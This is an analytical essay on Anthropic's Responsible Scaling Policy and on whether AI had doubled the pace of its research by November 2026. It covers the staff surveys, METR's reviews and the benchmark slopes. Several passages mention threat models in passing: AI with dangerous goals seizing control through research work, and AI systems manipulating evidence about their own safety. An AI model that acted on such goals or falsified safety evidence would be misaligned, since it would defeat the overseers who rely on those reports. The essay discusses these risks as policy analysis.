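| A Risk Report every three to six months | Commitment, with or without the threshold |
| Outside review of a Risk Report | Commitment if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions |
| Delaying development or deployment | Commitment in two competitive situations |
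| Security against top-tier states and the company's own insiders | Recommendation for the industry |

Having to report on its goals can still put pressure on a company to meet them. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the moonshot projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. It has also promised to try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. But launching a project is much easier than achieving its purpose, and the goals that matter at this threshold are the hardest ones.

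Outside review is the clearest new obligation. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise both the reasoning and the redactions, but they cannot stop a release. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

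The industry recommendations are far more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a top-tier state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also restrict its most privileged insiders, including its chief executive, and allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since those systems may by then be doing much of the safety research. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards on its own.

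### The end of the pledge to pause

Before version 3.0, the RSP contained a simpler promise. In March 2025, and in the same words in May, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did, so Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

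Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping it. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests could no longer show that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

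Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for changing the promise openly.

These reasons explain why Anthropic can't guarantee the safeguards, but they don't show that it can't pause, since a company can stop training a model without anyone's help. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, they would fall behind and lose their ability to do safety research, and the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals. Anthropic also conceded in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

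Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

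Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. In that situation, the old pledge would have hurt Anthropic most, and a pause by Anthropic alone would do the least to reduce the overall danger. The company clarified in April that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that this option is more than a formality, but the RSP did not clearly require the delay.

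### Whether Anthropic loosened the threshold as its models approached it

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or any other leading company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks they should need much better reasons to do so when a model is about to cross a threshold, and should sometimes accept the drawbacks of keeping a rule they now consider mistaken.

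The timing of the changes gives this criticism some support. In May 2025, the month it first activated third-level safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third-level security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out AI R&D-4 was becoming harder, and two weeks later it removed that threshold. In April, shortly after its researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, it ruled out the reading under which doubled productivity would have been enough. The stricter July definition took effect a week before 15 July, the cutoff date for the August Risk Report's assessment of the company's models.

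Each change has a reasonable explanation. Companies tend to discover flaws in a definition when they first apply it, so even an honest company can be expected to make some revisions near the threshold. The April rewording may have stated what Anthropic had always meant. The removal of AI R&D-4 is harder to defend. Anthropic had reported that it could barely rule out a crossing, and it could have kept that threshold as an early warning alongside the new one. In version 3.0 it acknowledged that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements might be sensible, but it didn't add any.

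At least one change made the threshold easier to reach. By counting expectations, Anthropic allowed itself to cross the threshold before its data proved a doubling, and it did so in November. A company determined never to cross the threshold would probably not have done that. On 12 November, Zinner found no entry newer than the August Risk Report on Anthropic's policy page, so the company doesn't appear to have rewritten the definition again before announcing that it had met it. But by then the announcement obliged Anthropic to do much less than it would have under the 2025 pledge.

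## How Anthropic judged its models against the threshold, 2025 to October 2026

Until November 2026, Anthropic judged every model it assessed to be below the AI research threshold, but over a year and a half the evidence for that judgment changed almost completely. In 2025 Anthropic could still cite research tasks that Claude failed. Once Claude began to pass them, the company asked its staff whether the model could do a colleague's job. In 2026 it turned to measuring how fast its models were improving.

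### Tests that Claude began to pass

From the Claude 4 system cards onwards, Anthropic used two suites of AI research tasks. In the first, Claude must improve machine-learning code or solve a problem by training a smaller model. The second is closer to the daily work of Anthropic's researchers, with exercises from training materials for alignment research and scaled-down versions of projects the researchers have done. Anthropic also used the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software problems that human engineers have confirmed are solvable.

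Tests like these are much better at showing that a model lacks an ability than at showing that it has one. A junior researcher could do most of the tasks, so a model that fails them can't replace a junior researcher. A model that passes them may still be unable to, because the job also involves vague instructions, long projects and decisions about what to do first. Bayes' rule shows what happens to such a test as models improve:

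odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result with the ability / chance of this result without it)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to replace a junior researcher would fail the test 5% of the time, and a model without that ability would fail 80% of the time. A failure would then divide the odds that the model has the ability by 16. A few generations later, models without the ability might pass as often as models with it, 95% of the time, so a pass would not change the odds.

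Anthropic reached roughly this point between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 was close to saturating the company's AI research tests, the point at which a better model could hardly score higher. Three months later, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that most of its automated tests no longer provided "useful evidence for ruling out" autonomy at the fourth safety level, according to an excerpt in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). One test involves speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427x speedup, according to the business blog SmarterX, above the 300x that Anthropic treated as equal to 40 hours of human work.

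Harder tests would have helped, but they are difficult to build because they would need to include ambiguous projects that take a person weeks, and a program can't easily grade the results.

### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed some of its heaviest Claude users. The median respondent felt twice as productive with the model, and the average estimate was more than three times as productive. For Opus 4.6, it surveyed 16 technical employees and included people from infrastructure and maintenance to make the group more representative.

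Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether anyone thought it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act and keep track of its work). It reported that nobody thought so.

In the first round of answers, five of the 16 people chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, even when contacted. The correct count is therefore 15 people who thought it unlikely and one missing answer. Anthropic also said it expected such assessments to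 become much more ambiguous.

The reasons staff gave are more informative than the count. They said Opus 4.6 couldn't manage itself through an ambiguous week-long task and didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. They credited it with "raw power" but found that it lacked taste, lost sight of the wider context in large codebases and revised plans poorly when it learned something new. An automated test would probably miss most of these weaknesses, which a colleague would notice within days.

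The same people estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. None of them thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

In February 2026 Anthropic also published the sabotage report it had promised on Opus 4.6, according to a company statement reprinted by NDTV. The report covered much of what Anthropic would have had to provide if the model had crossed the old junior-researcher threshold, so a mistaken verdict would matter less. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version but promised the full text to its internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers.

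### The February 2026 verdict in full

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under version 3 of the RSP. Its section on automated R&D describes three dangers. Very fast technical progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries. AI with dangerous goals could use its role in research to take control of civilisation from people. And automated AI research could speed up AI itself so much that many other risks arrive at once. Anthropic's "best working guess" was that automated R&D is the threat most likely to transform the world. Its staff had not agreed on a probability, but the company considered harm on that scale at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything people do to advance a key field.

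Anthropic then argued that the current risk was very low:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for others, such as energy, robotics and cyberwarfare.
2. Opus 4.6 could not yet perform at the level of an entry-level researcher or engineer, so it was far from being able to automate all of the company's AI R&D.
3. Anthropic's other models were weaker than Opus 4.6.
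4. The risk of catastrophe was therefore very low, and would be even if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

It listed five pieces of evidence about Opus 4.6.

| Evidence | Result | Support for "not yet" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average | Some, but only for software engineering |
| First suite of AI research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks | None |
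| Second suite of AI research tasks | 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out a junior researcher's ability | None |
| Survey of 16 staff | Nobody counted as expecting a drop-in junior researcher within three months | The main support |
| Pace of improvement between models | Steady exponential progress for about a year | Some, but Anthropic had low confidence in it |

The 0.6 limit reflected the judgement of the suite's designer. Opus 4.6 narrowly exceeded it, so Anthropic could no longer cite the suite as evidence that the model fell short of a junior researcher, though the score did not prove that the model equalled one. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 might be approaching a junior researcher's level on well-defined tasks with clear success criteria, and that its remaining limitations were "getting harder to demonstrate".

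To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic asked how much more computing power its previous model would have needed to match the new one. In the RSP's example, effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, so an answer of nine times would represent a normal year of progress. If the new model appeared six months after the old one, the pace would have doubled. This method addresses acceleration directly, while the other four rows are about what Claude can do. In February the method was at an early stage.

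Anthropic's verdict of "very low" risk rested almost entirely on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Anthropic's safeguards against this particular danger were to watch for new research abilities and dangerous goals, and it planned to strengthen them as models approached the threshold. It didn't argue that these safeguards would contain a model that could automate research, so the verdict would have had little other support if Anthropic had been wrong about Claude's abilities. Anthropic partly acknowledged this, writing that its Risk Reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident.

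### METR's objections

METR began reviewing this section on 6 March 2026, and its review came out in May. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review and some of the results on pace. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but concluded that Anthropic had not shown this.

METR's most serious criticism of the survey was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as fifteen who put it at 1%. A 45% chance that a model could soon replace junior researchers would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

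The wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the fourth safety level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing could lead people to understate what the model could do. It had a similar worry about the follow-ups, since Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. From the summaries it received, METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard.

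METR listed the sample of 16 as a minor issue. That ranking makes sense, because even 1,000 answers to the same question would not distinguish 45% from 1%. METR considered it a significant problem that employees are poor judges of such matters. In METR's own experiments, developers had misjudged how much AI sped up their work, and Anthropic was asking employees to predict the best results anyone could get from a model they had only recently begun to use.

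METR's other two significant objections were to the argument itself. One was that Anthropic had asserted, without arguing for it, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought the assertion was probably true but wanted evidence, such as experts' attempts to automate their own work in several fields.

Anthropic had also argued that the risk was low because Claude couldn't fully automate research, and METR was uncertain whether that followed. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction, research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still become enormously faster. Anthropic's description of the threshold covered models that "otherwise dramatically accelerate" research, so this was a gap in the argument by the company's own standard.

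The survey gives some indication of how much that gap mattered. By Greenblatt's formula, the mean self-reported gain of 152% would make AI progress about 1.7 times as fast with the same number of chips. The self-reports were probably too high, but they concern speed, and Anthropic used the survey mainly to rule out replacement.

METR accepted the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed with the verdict. Public use can't provide evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff have used, and by the time the review came out, those staff had been using the more capable Mythos Preview since at least March. METR stated that its review did not cover that model.

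On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of the review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to state that one respondent had never directly answered the main question, and that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements in scaffolding. METR dropped two objections from the second version because of these corrections, but the corrections only made the description of the survey more accurate. METR's objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning from full automation to risk remained. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

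### From ability to pace

Anthropic had begun to change its approach before METR published. In the April card for Mythos Preview, it assessed whether AI was doubling the pace of progress and concluded that it was "well short" of that. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the card, describes the danger in the same two parts as before: AI that fully automates the work of large research teams, or otherwise dramatically accelerates it. So Anthropic was now giving more attention to acceleration, which its February argument had largely skipped.

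Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain in March. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, just above a doubling. Anthropic expected less than a doubling even from a gain of that size, so it must have assumed that productivity has a weaker effect on progress than Greenblatt's formula does. That assumption is defensible, since nobody knows the right exponent, but Anthropic's verdict depended on it as much as on anything the staff reported.

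Benchmarks can measure the pace of AI progress without relying on people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic uses the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. When the scores are plotted against time, an acceleration appears as a steeper slope. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before a certain date and by 17 points a year afterwards, the new pace would be 1.7 times the old one.

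Readers cannot tell from the slope whether AI or extra chips caused the change. Since Anthropic finishes only a few major models a year, one unusually strong model near the end of the period measured can change the estimate considerably.

In August, Anthropic reported early signs of acceleration. It said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Zinner reported that Anthropic attributed the speed-up in progress during 2025 mainly to causes other than AI. The verdict depends heavily on that explanation, which is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without Claude.

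Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated R&D from very low to low. It made the same change for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covered Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Mythos and which the company did not plan to release.

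The August assessment partly addressed METR's objection about other fields. Anthropic consulted 31 specialists for an analysis that included chips, robotics, biotechnology, energy, neurotechnology and military systems, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. Expert opinion has some of the same weaknesses as a staff survey, but robotics specialists can judge progress in their field better than Anthropic's researchers can.

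Anthropic's speed-up estimates rose in its autumn system cards, to at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card, according to thezvi.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Anthropic's estimate | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Risk Report | Steady progress, no clear acceleration | Low confidence |
| April | Mythos Preview card | AI "well short" of doubling the pace | Survey figure probably too high |
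| August | Risk Report | Research significantly faster with AI, but less than twice as fast | Growing uncertainty about the risks |
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times | A lower bound |
| October | Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 times | Approximate |

The last two rows may not measure the same thing, so they don't establish that the pace rose by 0.2 in a month. thezvi compares the 1.5 with Greenblatt's forecast of how much progress would speed up in 2026, and the 1.7 with METR's later estimate of the slope of the AECI. It is also unclear how much of either figure Anthropic attributed to AI.

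"At least 1.5 times" is also an odd basis for a verdict of "not yet", since the true figure could be 2. An open question counts as a no under the current RSP, but the same estimate would have supported that verdict much less well in 2025, when doubt counted against the model.

### Late indicators and a company judging itself

A slope is also slow to show a change of pace. Suppose progress runs at normal speed for six months and then at double speed for the next six. The company makes 18 months of normal progress that year, so its average pace is 1.5 times normal, well below a doubling, even though it has been moving at double speed for half a year. The benchmark scores themselves also lag, which adds to the delay.

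The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, adding more recent internal models raised it from the 1.7 in the Haiku card to about 1.9, a correction outsiders could not have made. Anthropic is much better placed than anyone else to notice an acceleration early, but it also has the most to lose from announcing one, since crossing the threshold brings new obligations and unwelcome attention.

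Because Anthropic found in August that its models had not crossed the threshold, the RSP's requirement for outside review did not apply. Such a review could have tested that finding.

Anthropic defends its method by saying that it can judge a model's abilities best in AI research, and that it surveys a range of staff so as not to hear only from enthusiasts. It has also been fairly open about the method's weaknesses, publishing the score that exceeded its own limit and admitting low confidence in its early measurements of pace. Since April it has also counted expected acceleration, which reduces the lag but relies on the company's own forecasts.

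The numbers are not evidence that Anthropic was trying to hide an acceleration. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. Anthropic's September estimate was higher than Greenblatt's forecast. If Anthropic was slow to recognise the acceleration, independent researchers were slower, though they had far less information.

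Anthropic also invited METR to examine its August claim and gave it 11 weeks inside the company, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

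## The November 2026 assessment and the finding that the threshold was met

METR published its review of the August Risk Report alongside a broader study of how much AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. The review covered July's models. In the study, which covered October, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its AI research threshold.

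According to the German translation of the study in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to produce one. Most of the METR staff who worked on the study now think a doubling is likely, though they still disagree among themselves and are very unsure how large the acceleration is.

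### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR took no payment. In a statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

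Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for. In METR's own summary, which thezvi quotes at length, the material included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of how efficient the company's algorithms, training runs and chips had become
- headcounts, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, pull requests and spending on AI agents over time
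- staff surveys, internal analyses and documents on research that AI had done by itself

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR and Anthropic had agreed on the topics in advance and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic decided that information was too sensitive to share even with METR.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who it believes are the company's best-informed researchers on measuring acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. Their help must have saved METR from many mistakes, but METR also learned how to interpret the evidence partly from the people whose conclusions it was checking.

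The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything that was not already public, and did so heavily. The public version therefore centres on the benchmark trend, although METR found other evidence more informative.

### The slope of the AECI

METR compared the yearly growth in the AECI scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and found that it was 1.9 times as fast afterward. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed 23 months to gain 29 points. This is what METR meant when it wrote that the company had made roughly two years of historical progress in one.

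The estimated ratio of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This interval accounts only for random error, assuming METR's method is right. Thomas writes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more than that when METR makes different choices in the analysis. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

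One such choice is which period to treat as normal. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. If the normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of 1.6. The RSP's baseline is the fastest progress Anthropic ever sustained without much help from AI. That rate can't be lower than the average for the period, so METR's central estimate would be at most 1.9 by the RSP's standard.

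The conclusion also depends on which models are included. thezvi accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single leap at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models' scores don't fit that interpretation, because they keep rising steeply after the leap. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a compromise, with a jump at Mythos and then growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the scores quite well. Growth at that rate would add about 25 points in a year, so a one-off jump of about four points would account for the rest.

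Opus was Anthropic's top class throughout the 19 months before October 2025, and the following year included the move to the larger Mythos. A long-run average should include such occasional increases in size, but a short period that contains one will look fast next to one that doesn't. This is also the basis of Ord's lower estimate of 1.4. The objection probably lowers METR's figure somewhat, but it doesn't eliminate the acceleration, and dprkay agrees that METR has refuted the idea that there was only a jump.

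dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased entries, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. If that is right, these points add less independent evidence for the steeper trend than their number suggests.

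### What the scores leave out

The AECI measures tasks that a program or a marking scheme can grade. METR therefore limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and was less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks that the gap between the two kinds of work is large and growing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and argues that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict.

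This is good evidence against treating a benchmark trend as a measure of usefulness. It bears less directly on METR's finding, because Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has published nothing as detailed. Staff at different companies may also have given their models harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the success rate. METR mentioned the opposite discrepancy, that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

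METR returned to the subject two weeks later with tests of publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the models' AI R&D abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A benchmark-based index needs a steady supply of tasks that the best models still fail. Without them, its slope will become less reliable as more comes to depend on it.

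### What caused the acceleration

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October. It reached that number partly by ruling out other explanations.

It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but a steady increase raises the slope equally before and after October 2025. The increase would have had to speed up to make the slope steeper, and METR, which had the figures, found that it hadn't. This finding doesn't cover the chips that researchers use for experiments, which are a separate input.

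More staff, better data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez, METR thought these factors couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. A breakthrough raises the scores of the models that use it, and then the pace of improvement should return to normal unless more breakthroughs follow. This reasoning works well for a single discovery or a new source of data, but less well for hiring, because a larger team keeps producing ideas. METR could at least check the hiring explanation against the headcounts.

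Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out as a cause of the faster progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks progress sped up partly because AI had become easier to improve, and gives reinforcement learning as the main example. If a new way of training keeps giving large returns for a year or two, the scores will rise faster for that long, whether people or AI do the research. METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% estimate is for October 2026, by which time AI's share had grown.

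In August, Anthropic had made a similar distinction. It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but it also believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing", as Zinner quotes from the Risk Report. The company and METR therefore agree that something else started the acceleration and that AI then became its main cause.

The direct public evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. METR found that its interviews and surveys were "consistent with" AI having caused a doubling, but they could be consistent with other causes too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

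### Employees who felt twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR had warned in May that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

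Greenblatt's formula gives an idea of how far the polls are from the benchmarks. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers who were 12 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of

12^0.55 ≈ 3.9

which is twice what METR measured. The formula can also run backwards. If AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level, researchers would have become about 2.7 times as productive. That is less than a quarter of what they reported, but close to the 2.5 that Kwa derived from lines of code in the spring. The exponent in the formula is a guess, so the agreement may be partly luck. Part of the gap may also be delay, because the models that employees were praising in October had not yet had time to show their effect in finished successors.

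The polls may still be useful for comparing one model with the next. If the same people exaggerate by the same amount each time, a doubling between Mythos 5 and its successor means they found the new model much more helpful. But the exaggeration can also grow between polls, especially when colleagues can see one another's answers.

### Whether AI had doubled the pace

Using the measured slope of 1.9 instead of the rounded doubling gives a slightly smaller estimate of AI's contribution. AI's 80% share of the 0.9 gain is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. The actual pace is about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI. METR did not publish this rough calculation, which the table repeats for both ends of the confidence interval.

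| Pace after October 2025, with the old pace as 1 | Pace with only AI's part of the gain | Actual pace compared with the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 times |

At the central estimate, every number in the row is below 2, so even if AI had caused the entire acceleration, the observed pace would be just short of a doubling. Anthropic has crossed the threshold under every interpretation at the top of the interval, and is well short of it at the bottom. The calculation also overstates AI's contribution in one respect, because it applies the 80% estimated for October 2026 to a slope that covers the whole year, and AI's share was smaller at the start.

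The benchmark trend therefore can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It has, or is about to, on the loose reading of the RSP, but it hasn't on the strict reading unless the scores underestimate the change. Either answer may depend on what one expects of the next models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the looser view. She works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. On 6 November, she judged that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR's 80% figure easily meets that standard. Her case is weaker on the pace, because METR's average is an easier baseline to exceed than the one in the RSP.

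Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned toward the opposite view about the models of 15 July. That doesn't contradict Cotra, who was writing about November. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in nearly four months.

### What METR expected to happen next

METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It considered four possible shortages: new algorithmic improvements, chips for training, chips for experiments, and data. But its understanding of these had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it wrote that it was not confident in the result. thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't tell how near any of these limits might be.

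METR concluded from this that there was a significant risk of further acceleration. It also had some evidence that certain growth rates had recently risen again, and it heard that fully autonomous AI work would soon matter more. McCandlish relayed METR's view that the pace could by default accelerate further, but did not say whether he shared it.

Some readers extrapolated much further. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi thinks a similar extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

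A simplified example shows how such short dates can arise. Suppose the pace of research takes a year to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because research is going faster. The next doublings take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and all of them fit into one further year. This result depends on each doubling requiring no more research than the last. If good ideas become harder to find, or experiments have to wait for chips, later doublings take longer and no longer all fit into that year.

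Davidson examined that assumption more carefully than most. He asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of chips stayed fixed, and he broke the loop into three steps:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More labour leads to more research effort overall, even without more chips.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

He became much more confident in the first step, because a moderate rise in capability had apparently brought a large rise in useful labour. He changed his mind only a little about the second. If progress has doubled through labour alone, the strictest bottleneck theories, which he has seen economists endorse, must be wrong. But chips could still become the limit a little later, which was the version he had always found most plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has trained at yet. He thought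 the evidence on the third step pointed slightly upwards.

Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. This seems right, because METR measured a single acceleration, over one year, at one company that was also buying chips as fast as it could. That is good evidence about whether AI can help with research, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI has no more chips to use.

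### Four statements in sixteen days

Anthropic told investors about the threshold in stages. According to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company made its S-1 public on 26 October and added most of the missing financial information in an amendment on 2 November. It filed a second amendment on 10 November, the day after it released Mythos 5.2 and its system card. Zinner compared the texts.

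| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | S-1 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration in time |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
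| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the last of these, Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

These statements can all be true. Suppose, for illustration, that scores up to and including Mythos 5.2 show progress at 1.9 times the normal rate, and that Anthropic forecasts 2.3 times for the models it will train next. Progress through Mythos 5.2 would then be below the threshold, though the wide interval around 1.9 would make that conclusion uncertain, and the forecast progress would be above it. Anthropic also wrote in the card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff, so the other way of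 meeting the threshold played no part in the finding.

The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" is smaller than it sounds, because expected progress counts. A company that firmly expects to double its pace has already met the threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic thought this might happen soon, and by 10 November it expected it to. It hasn't explained what changed in those eight days. METR's study came out during that time, but Anthropic can't have learned much from its publication, since it must have already read the report to redact it.

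Anthropic's added admission that its method of tracking its own pace had failed at least once deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic had a legal reason to add it, because a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as merely possible when it has already occurred. It is unclear whether the regulator asked for the change. The National Law Review notes that companies often revise their filings after comments from the regulator's staff, but may also do so for their own reasons.

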